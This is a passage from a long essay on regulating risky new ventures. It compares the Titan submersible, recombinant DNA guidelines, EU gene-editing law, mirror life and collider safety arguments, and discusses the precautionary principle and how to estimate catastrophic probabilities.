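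One of OceanGate's technicians, who had worked for the Coast Guard, told Rush that giving customers a different title did not change the fact that they had paid. Rush told him that if the Coast Guard became a problem, he would "buy himself a congressman". The technician later resigned over the legality of the business.

Like OceanGate, other companies were looking for an exception. Tourist submersibles made up 37% of those built between 1960 and 1993, but only 18% of those built between 1994 and 2017. The category "other" rose from almost nothing to 68%. An industry representative told investigators that manufacturers had learned to describe their vessels as something other than tourist submersibles. The Coast Guard's guidance on passenger submersibles did little to stop this, because it was voluntary and older than the 1993 law.

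The NTSB blamed the disaster mainly on OceanGate's inadequate engineering but named the weak rules as a contributing cause. According to Berkemeyer's *Final Titan Report Reveals What Caused Deadly Submersible Implosion*, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada also found design flaws, a defective hull and a lack of oversight.

### Accepted and imposed risks

There is a good case for regulating risks that people accept less strictly than risks that others impose on them. An adventurer may decide that seeing the *Titanic* or the Earth from space is worth a danger that no regulator would allow an airline to create. An airline passenger over the Caribbean gets nothing from a Starship test and has no chance to refuse the risk. Workers at a neighbouring launch site fall between the two, and the launch limits allow them to face ten times the risk allowed for a member of the public, presumably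 because working there involves some choice and some knowledge of the danger.

But consent depends on information, and Titan's customers could not have had enough. They might have known that the submersible was experimental, but even OceanGate did not know how strong the hull was or that it was damaged, and its staff's explanation of the bang was wrong. A written warning that the vehicle was uncertified would not have fixed this, because it would have told customers that nobody had checked the vehicle but not what a check would have found. Informed consent in spaceflight has the same weakness. The NTSB did not treat the customers' willingness to dive as a reason to leave such vessels unregulated.

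Risks that participants accept can also burden other people. Ships and aircraft from several countries searched for Titan for four days, and one crew lost a remotely operated vehicle by sending it below its rated depth. Like people flying on an air route where debris falls, the rescuers had not agreed to the venture, though the burden on them was much smaller.

The NTSB asked the Coast Guard to commission a panel of experts, use its findings to write binding rules and update the 1993 guidance. It also asked the Coast Guard to propose that the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, make its existing guidelines for passenger submersibles mandatory. The Coast Guard's investigators made 17 recommendations, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). The BBC's *Titan implosion that killed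 all five on board was 'preventable', says report* quotes their chair, Jason Neubauer, who wanted stronger oversight but also "clear options" for operators whose ideas do not fit the existing rules.

By October 2025 the Coast Guard and OSHA had set up joint training and procedures for handling complaints like Lochridge's. The change is modest, but in 2018 it might have brought his report to people who knew how to inspect a submersible. The proposed binding rules would do more, because they would require a company to prove that its hull was sound before carrying any customers.

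## Genetic engineering under two precautionary regimes

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Nobody knew how the resulting organisms would behave outside a test tube, and any that escaped from a laboratory could multiply. American scientists stopped some of the experiments, and the government then lifted restrictions in stages as evidence came in. Europe adopted a similarly cautious law on genetically modified crops in 1990, and most of it is still in force.

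### The moratorium and the guidelines

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in some rodents. Another biologist asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped and spread through the population, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of work. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was putting DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, into bacteria that would copy it. The request had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied.

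About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should happen next. They agreed that most experiments could resume under safeguards matched to the estimated danger, and that a few should wait. They also backed *biological containment*, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned these conclusions into guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful habits, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest viruses. Biological containment ran from EK1, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, through EK2, a deliberately crippled version, to EK3, a crippled version that had also passed tests in animals and people. For experiments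 that copied random fragments of DNA, the requirements included these:

| Source of the DNA | Laboratory and host |
|---|---|
| Bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |
| Adult fish, frogs and reptiles | P2 with EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 with EK2 |
| Adult primates, including humans | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |

The ranking was based on a guess that DNA from animals closely related to humans was more likely to carry viruses that could infect people, and nobody had measured whether it was.

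EK2 was an outcome-based standard that allowed no more than one cell in 100 million to maintain the foreign DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. Testing cannot confirm a similarly low failure rate for an airliner, but it is much easier to test enough bacteria. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one in 100 million requires testing 300 million cells and finding no survivors, and a single millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion. Even so, it took nearly two years after Asilomar to produce and certify the first EK2 strain. The results also applied only to the conditions that researchers had thought to test.

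The guidelines banned some work, including copying genes for potent toxins and releasing modified organisms into the environment. Institutions that took NIH money had to follow them, while companies could do so voluntarily. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard, suspended the riskier experiments for several months while a panel of residents questioned experts. The panel then let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards.

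### Testing the feared hazards

To cause the harm that the moratorium was meant to prevent, a modified bacterium would have to escape, survive in people, spread between them and deliver its foreign DNA in a harmful form. Researchers could test some of these steps separately.

British bacteriologists fed K-12 to volunteers, and the bacteria usually disappeared within days. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease, a field with few representatives at Asilomar, reviewed the evidence at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. They concluded that K-12 could not become an epidemic strain by accident. Other researchers had deliberately given it genes from harmful strains and had failed to make it dangerous. In the same year biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so a bacterium that picks up a random piece of animal DNA can rarely make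 a working protein from it.

The most direct experiment used polyoma, a virus that can infect a mouse with only a few particles. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH, working in a P4 laboratory, put the virus's complete DNA into K-12. They fed the bacteria to some mice and injected others, and found no infection from the living bacteria. Some of the purified recombinant DNA did infect mice when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself. Critics argued that one virus in one weakened host could not represent every possible combination. This was a reasonable objection to a general claim of safety, but the experiment was a severe test of whether the particular accident that Berg's colleague had worried about could happen, because the researchers had given the bacteria every opportunity to cause it.

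NIH revised the guidelines at the end of 1978, exempting about a third of experiments and lowering the containment required for many others. It loosened them several more times over the next few years. By 1982, when the FDA approved human insulin made by modified bacteria, most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions or no approval. Under the guidelines, NIH still requires special review for the more dangerous work.

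The polyoma results appeared in print in 1979, after the first large relaxation of the rules, so NIH relied at that stage mostly on the volunteer studies and expert judgement. Scientists also had an interest in the outcome, since the rules were slowing their research. Still, the tests gave reasons, beyond the absence of accidents, to think the danger had been small, which partly answers Parson's worry that the researchers may just have been lucky.

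### Who was left out

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists at Asilomar had made public policy in private. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that by defining the problem as containment, which they were equipped to solve, the scientists kept wider questions about the technology away from the public.

The organisers had deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended the meeting while their government was setting up a secret weapons programme that would later use genetic engineering. Crippled strains and sealed laboratories reduce the chance of an accident but do not stop a researcher who wants to cause harm.

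Berg replied in a 2008 essay in *Nature* that the narrow agenda had allowed a large and divided group to agree in a few days. He also thought scientists from public institutions had earned trust by raising the alarm themselves, with journalists in the room, before companies had much money at stake. A treaty banning biological weapons already existed and came into force a month after the meeting.

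Berg's reply is convincing about accidents, because the scientists had discovered the problem and nobody else yet understood it well enough to write the rules. It is weaker on misuse, because the treaty had no means of inspection and the Soviet Union broke it. The complaint about self-regulation also had some effect. In 1978 the government enlarged the committee that advised NIH on the guidelines and reserved a share of the seats for people from outside the field.

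### Modified crops in Europe

Under European law, whether a plant needs approval depends on how it was made. A 2001 directive, which replaced one from 1990, covers organisms whose genetic material has been changed in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. A company that wants to sell such a plant must submit evidence that it is safe. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the evidence, and then national governments vote. They often fail to reach the required majority for or against approval, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides. Since 2015, individual countries have also been able to ban the cultivation of crops that the EU has approved.

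This process screens crops through a political decision as well as a scientific one. European farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. The International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-biotech Applications, which promotes the technology, counted about 112,000 hectares of it in 2019, or about 0.06% of the roughly 190 million hectares of modified crops worldwide. But European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported modified soya, so Europeans have been more cautious about growing modified crops than about using them.

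The law may not be the main reason for the near absence of genetically modified crops. In *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, GMWatch, a group that campaigns against the technology, attributes it to resistance from consumers and the market. If GMWatch is right, easier approval would change less than either side expects.

Gene editing made it harder to defend regulating plants by how they are made. Plant breeders have long exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals, which cause random mutations, and kept the useful plants. As Potter Clarkson's *EU Trilogue Opens Regulatory Pathway For Plants Developed Using New Genomic Techniques* (2026) explains, European law exempts these plants from its rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs). Editing tools such as CRISPR change DNA at a chosen place. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled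 that the exemption does not cover mutation methods that appeared, or mostly developed, after the 2001 GMO directive. A plant with a single planned change therefore needed full approval, even though plants with many random mutations were exempt.

The court was interpreting a law that exempted methods with a long safety record. That makes some sense, since breeding with radiation is a repeated activity and gene editing was new. But the danger comes from the plant itself, whatever the safety record of the method used to make it, and both methods can produce exactly the same DNA. When they do, no laboratory test can tell the two plants apart, as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) acknowledges, so an inspector could not enforce the distinction.

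### The new rules on gene editing

The new regulation covers plants made by altering DNA at chosen places or inserting DNA from species the plant could be crossed with. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law, as do all modified animals and microbes. The new regulation divides the plants it covers into two categories.

Category 1 is for plants that could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant must stay within limits on the size and number of its genetic changes. Plants with more copies of the genome in each cell, such as bread wheat, which has six, are allowed more changes in total because they can carry more mutations. Once a national or EU authority confirms that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from nearly all GMO rules. Category 2 covers the rest, which still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

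A plant designed to tolerate weedkiller or produce a known insecticide goes into category 2, however small the change. This exception is based on the plant's effects in the field. Farmers who spray a tolerant crop carelessly can end up with resistant weeds, no matter how breeders produced the crop.

According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), countries may still ban the cultivation of category 2 plants, and foods made from them must carry a label. For category 1 plants, the label goes on the seed bag, and a public database lists the varieties. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

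Six national governments voted against the rules in the Council of the European Union in April 2026, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. Parliament approved the text on 17 June by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *NGT update*. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and until then edited plants remain under the old GMO rules, according to the European Commission. Europe will have taken ten years to change the result of the 2018 ruling, whereas NIH first relaxed its rules substantially four and a half years after the call for a moratorium.

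The courts could still annul the regulation. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that two cases had been registered by late September 2026. Slovakia argues that edited plants are GMOs because the court said so in 2018, according to SAFE (2026), a food campaign group that supports the case. This argument is weak on its own, because the court was interpreting a directive, which legislators are free to change.

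taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* quotes Gerd Winter, the lawyer for a coalition of eight companies and four farming associations. He objects that the number of altered DNA letters is a poor guide to risk, since a small change can have a large effect on how a plant works. Boeing's MCAS is a good example of a small modification with very large effects. But a conventional breeder can also produce a small change with a large effect, and sell the seed without this kind of safety review. This objection therefore supports looking at the traits of *all* new plants more than it supports special treatment for edited ones. Winter also expects pollen to carry the edited genes into organic crops and wild plants. His concern for organic farmers holds even if the plants are perfectly safe, because the farmers could still lose contracts or certification.

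### The precautionary principle

The EU treaties require environmental policy to be "based on the precautionary principle" but do not define it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2002) describes versions ranging from weak to strong.

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible damage. Governments adopted wording of this kind at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Few people object to this version, which lets regulators act before the proof is complete but doesn't specify what they should do.

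The strong version of the precautionary principle requires precautions even when nobody can show that harm is likely, and anyone who wants to go ahead with an activity must prove that it is safe. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature came close to this when it suggested that activities should not proceed if their potential harms are not fully understood.

Sunstein, an American legal scholar, rejects the strong version because it "leads in no directions at all". Growing a modified crop may carry some danger, so the principle forbids it. But a ban may leave farmers using more insecticide or losing more food to disease, and nobody can prove those results are harmless, so the principle forbids the ban as well. He thinks people fail to notice this because they consider only some of the consequences. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, assume nature is benign, and focus on dangers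 that come easily to mind.

In practice, legislators avoid the paralysis by applying the burden of proof only to what is new. This makes the rule usable but doesn't justify it. It also brings back Huber's complaint that screening protects old dangers from safer replacements.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a different defence in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He limited the principle to cases that meet three conditions borrowed from John Rawls's work on justice: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, so that the principle does not apply to every imaginable disaster. He argued that when all these conditions hold, it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case.

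Some invented numbers show how the conditions work. Suppose that going ahead with a project is worth 10 if it turns out to be safe and −1,000,000 if it does not, while waiting is worth 8 either way. If the chance of disaster is p, going ahead has the higher expected value only when

10(1 − p) − 1,000,000p > 8,

which means that p must be below about one in 500,000. If nobody can say whether p is one in a thousand or one in a billion, the calculation can't settle the matter. Waiting gives up only 2 and removes the worst outcome. But now suppose that waiting could itself lead to a famine worth −1,000,000. Both options then have an unacceptable worst case, and Gardiner's principle no longer favours waiting. Sunstein's objection applies again.

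Sunstein later accepted a precautionary principle for catastrophes. The philosopher Daniel Steel thought Gardiner's conditions were too narrow because they leave out serious harms whose probabilities are partly known. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), he answered the charge of paralysis by requiring consistency, meaning that the standard of evidence and harm used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. If a faint suspicion of harm is enough to ban a crop, a faint suspicion that the ban would do equal harm is enough to reject the ban, and the regulator must require better evidence on both sides. Among the precautions that pass this test, Steel would choose the least costly.

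### Applying the principle to both regimes

In 1974 the recombinant DNA experiments met Gardiner's conditions fairly well. Nobody could estimate the chance of an epidemic, an epidemic of cancer would have been unacceptable, and a delay of some months would take little more than the researchers' time. The moratorium also passed Steel's test, because nobody had comparable grounds for thinking a short pause would cause a disaster. By 1982 the experiments had made the feared accident look unlikely and diabetics stood to benefit from the work, so the principle that had supported the moratorium no longer supported strict limits on most of the research.

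European crop law is much harder to defend in this way. Farmers outside Europe have grown modified crops since the 1990s, on areas larger than most countries, without the disasters that some opponents predicted. Some harms have appeared, such as weeds that survive weedkiller, but they are limited. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of EU-funded work by more than 500 research groups and concluded that modified organisms are not inherently riskier than conventionally bred plants, but the rules on growing them stayed in place.

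Supporters of the rules can fairly reply that most of this experience comes from a few crops altered to tolerate weedkiller or resist insects. A plant altered to make a medicine, for example, would be closer to a novel venture. That is a reason to examine unusual traits, but a weak reason to require the same approval for an edited plant that a breeder could have produced with radiation, and the new regulation reflects this.

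Europeans may also want strict rules for other reasons. Sunstein notes that European farmers have invoked precaution to keep out American competitors. Much of the opposition to the 2026 regulation concerned patents and who controls the seed supply. These are legitimate political issues, but safety experiments cannot resolve them, which may help explain why the evidence had so little effect.

The NIH rules were also easier to change than the European directive. NIH could revise the conditions attached to its grants on the advice of a committee that met several times a year. The Asilomar moratorium named the experiments it covered and led to a meeting seven months later, which gave it a way to end. This is relevant to proposals to pause AI development. The European directive contained no provision for relaxing its rules in response to particular findings, so changing it required new legislation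 and agreement among governments that had disagreed for decades.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. *Mirror life* would be made entirely from the opposite forms. It does not exist, but chemists have made some of the molecules it would need.

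In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror organism, and published a 299-page technical report with the warning. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had previously considered creating one a long-term goal but changed their minds after analysing the danger.

The immune system recognises many microbes by fitting its own molecules to theirs. The scientists argued that it may miss a mirror bacterium for the same reason that a left hand does not fit a right glove. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to attack it. A mirror bacterium would be at a disadvantage at first because it could not digest many of the nutrients around it. But some nutrients have no handedness, and the scientists thought that a sufficiently robust strain could live on what was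 available, spread through soil and water, and infect people, animals and plants.

All of this is inferred from the behaviour of separate molecules. British government advisers have noted that a mirror structure could also make it harder for a bacterium to infect cells, according to the Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* on kz24.news. The outcome is therefore much less certain than some headlines about the end of humanity imply.

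The people who feared recombinant DNA could do contained experiments and relax the rules if the results were good, but that method works only in part for mirror life. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to mirror proteins without making anything alive, and the results could raise or lower the estimate of danger, but the decisive test would require the organism itself. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a strategy for preventing mirror life in July 2026. As Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises the reasoning, the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible, so a government that waited for evidence of harm could be too late to act. In 1976 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had objected to the recombinant DNA guidelines because nobody can recall a new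 form of life. His warning proved excessive for K-12, which could barely survive in the gut, but it would apply much better to an organism with few natural enemies.

Mirror life meets Gardiner's conditions more clearly than either of the earlier cases. The worst outcome is extreme, nobody can reliably estimate its probability, and a ban would give up little. Mirror molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. The scientists therefore want to forbid creating a self-reproducing mirror organism unless strong evidence shows that it would be safe, and to let most work on mirror molecules continue. Other proposals would stop funding projects that aim to create a mirror cell, screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and restrict AI systems that could help to build one.

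It is harder to decide how close to a mirror cell research should be allowed to get. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could make useful drugs, but it would also bring researchers much closer to a mirror organism. Regulating only the finished cell may be too late, but a rule that covers every component would block work that is harmless by itself.

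Collingridge's dilemma is milder than usual here because there is time to settle this before an industry grows up around the technology. The scientists estimated in 2024 that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), also from RAND, gives a range of 10 to 30 years. In February 2025, researchers discussed mirror life at an Asilomar meeting marking 50 years since the original conference. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued their own warning in 2026, and specialists in synthetic biology, biosecurity and regulation met in Singapore that September.

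Governments have moved more slowly. Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (July 2026) that governments had not yet set out any policy response. Nield reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (November 2026) on research that may make it possible to detect mirror organisms. A detector could help enforce a ban or give early warning of a leak, but it would not remove the bacteria once they had spread.

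## Particle colliders and the first atomic test

Nobody can safely build a mirror organism to find out whether it would spread. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, had a similar problem in 1942. One of them had suggested that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and testing one to find out could have caused that disaster. They had to rely on arguments about the risk when deciding whether to proceed, as did the physicists who later built large particle colliders.

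### The fear of igniting the air

The physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, spreading the reaction around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, called this "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reproduces the 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled this.

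Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report. A fusion reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. The main loss is radiation from electrons in the very hot air. Most of this radiation escapes instead of heating more nitrogen, because air is so transparent to it. The physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that practically every sufficiently energetic collision caused a reaction. Even then, the losses were always at least about 1.6 times the gains, and the ratio fell that low only at tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb they were considering could make the air.

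Exaggerating each uncertain quantity was a good way to handle ignorance, but it could not account for a mechanism nobody had thought of. The report acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and called for further work. It also appeared more than a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions reached before Trinity had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

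Later checks supported the conclusion. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller had another group redo the analysis, and it got essentially the same answer. In the 1970s physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the ocean would take a bomb vastly larger than any ever built and 20 times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, than seawater contains.

### Where "three in a million" comes from

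Popular accounts often say that the Manhattan Project put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that the story reached the public through a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*. Buck, who had interviewed Compton, reported that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

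The physicist Adrian Kent could find no calculation behind the number. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he points out that the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which anyone could derive one. When he asked Bethe about the number in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

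Compton apparently never corrected the article, so Kent infers that he did say it. But the figure fits poorly with Compton's other statements. In his 1956 memoir, quoted in LaForge's *Trinity Bomb Test*, Compton recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. According to Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which LaForge also quotes, Compton had demanded a "firm and reliable conclusion" that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea.

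According to Bethe, Compton had never seen the calculations and went on worrying. In an oral history on Web of Stories, a physicist who worked with Konopinski also remembers Compton taking the danger seriously enough to make it a main argument for giving the bomb designers a separate place to work. The three-in-a-million figure is therefore poor evidence about the danger, but if Compton meant it, it shows how much risk he thought acceptable in wartime. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that chance amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

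Bethe's public statements became firmer. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time, and in the 1970s he wrote that there was "no chance whatever". The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by Horgan, suspects that Bethe later played down how much concern there had been in 1945. Outsiders could not check the risk at the time, because the work was secret and the physicists judging the danger were also building the bomb.

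### What a collider might create

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before it started, *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. But he added that the collider might produce strangelets, a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He also wrote that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", but the press took up the story anyway. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) finds it ironic that an attempt to calm one fear seems to have started another.

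A strangelet is a hypothetical clump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. For one to destroy the Earth, strange matter would have to be stable, and negatively charged lumps of it would have to exist. The collider would have to produce such a lump, which would have to survive being slowed by the surrounding matter. It would then attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, growing until it had converted the whole planet.

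Critics also feared that a collision could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or trigger *vacuum decay*. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If a collision pushed a tiny region into a lower state, the change could spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The physicists Wilczek, Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale, reviewed these possibilities for Brookhaven. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physics "firmly excluded" all three and that there was no reason to delay. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was planning similar experiments and had its own panel under Álvaro de Rújula. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found RHIC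 safe "beyond reasonable doubt" but admitted that someone could always invent a special hypothesis to get around their argument.

### The argument from cosmic rays

Both groups supported their theory with evidence from *cosmic rays*, fast particles from space. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, some of them with far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago. Colliders therefore have a long record of comparable natural trials. Few other novel ventures have one, and it is doubtful whether AI developers can offer anything similar.

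These trials differ from collider experiments, however, because a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so the debris keeps moving fast and is less likely to react with anything. In a collider two beams meet head-on, and the debris can be much slower. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets these collisions made, and newly forming stars would absorb them. The strangelets would then destroy the stars, so the number of stellar explosions astronomers see limits how often this can happen.

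The resulting limits depend heavily on the assumptions. Multiplying them by the six billion people then alive gives the expected deaths for RHIC's planned ten years of operation:

| Evidence | Upper limit on the chance of disaster | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon's survival, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| The Moon's survival, more cautious assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
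| The Moon's survival, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| The rate of exploding stars | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

These are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk may be zero. He objects to treating the limits as enough reassurance by themselves. Nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so a limit that allows 120 expected deaths is not enough to show that the risk is acceptable. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but the FAA makes the same kind of calculation for rockets. With six billion people at risk, its limit of 0.0001 expected casualties per launch would require the chance of disaster to be below one in 60 trillion.

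Kent derived an even stricter limit from British policy on nuclear waste, which aims to keep the chance of killing a handful of people below one in a million a year. Scaling this to the world's population puts the acceptable chance of killing everyone well below one in 10¹⁵ a year, and lower still if future generations count.

The reviewers had also misread their own numbers. The first version of the Brookhaven review derived a limit of one in 10,000 under its most cautious assumptions, and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but over that period their limit rises to 100%. Even the improved limits in the table are low, because they assume a risk at which the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would require limits three times higher.

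After Kent complained, the Brookhaven reviewers withdrew their reassuring remarks about the limits and said that the theoretical arguments were sufficient on their own. This is defensible, because a strangelet could do harm only if several unlikely things were all true. But as Kent understands it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. He knew of no attempt to renew the authorisation, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the old text.

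Some people at the two laboratories suggested comparing the risk with the chance that a large asteroid wipes out humanity, which may be about one in a billion a year. Kent answered that one danger does not justify adding another that is easy to avoid. A better objection to his strict limits is that basic research might one day save many lives. He accepted that this could justify taking a risk, but not calling it negligible.

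### Evidence from survivors

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found another weakness in the appeal to experience. The Earth's survival is only weak evidence that planet-destroying natural catastrophes are rare, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if such catastrophes destroyed most planets, the few remaining observers would look back on billions of years without one.

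They proposed using the date of the Earth's formation instead. If catastrophes were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, before destruction became widespread. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they calculated with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most once in a billion years. Earlier work had put the risk from colliders at less than a thousandth of the natural risk, so the limit for colliders was one in a trillion a year.

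A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, says that the calculation contains a fundamental error. If strangelets destroy planets one at a time after they form, a planet that forms late has the same chance of lasting 4.5 billion years as one that forms early, so we can't infer anything about the danger from when the Earth formed. The calculation works better for vacuum decay, which would also prevent new planets from forming in the region it destroyed.

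The reply weakens the new limit but does not affect the original warning about survivors. That warning matters less for some of the evidence, because astronomers would still be alive to notice if strangelets were destroying distant stars.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom published their correction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used this history to make a general point about very small probabilities. A safety report gives the chance of disaster *if its argument is sound*. A disaster can happen when the argument is sound or when it is flawed. Since these cases exclude each other, their probabilities add up:

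P(disaster) = P(disaster given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(disaster given a flawed argument) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Readers think there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The total is:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the first term would hardly help. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano said that the chance of a black-hole disaster at CERN's newer machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), was below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Even with that figure as the first term, the same doubts about the argument would keep the total at about one in a million.

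One flaw in a thousand arguments is not an especially pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in leading journals. The argument by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so even one chance in 10,000 of an error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that something is wrong. Physicists at Los Alamos left out a reaction involving one form of lithium when they predicted that their Castle Bravo bomb would explode with a force of four to eight megatons. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons in 1954, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

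Theories can also change. Advances in string theory later weakened Wilczek's reasons for thinking that accelerators could not make black holes, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the LHC's safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume a chance that low without a separate argument for it, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final word.

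This use of the formula is open to question, because most mistakes in a safety argument, including the one Tegmark and Bostrom found in the case for RHIC, do not make the danger real. Putting the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a million, instead of 0.15%, gives less than one expected death, and no experiment can show which estimate is right. The formula does show that a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ should not reassure anyone unless it comes with an estimate of how likely the argument is to be wrong.

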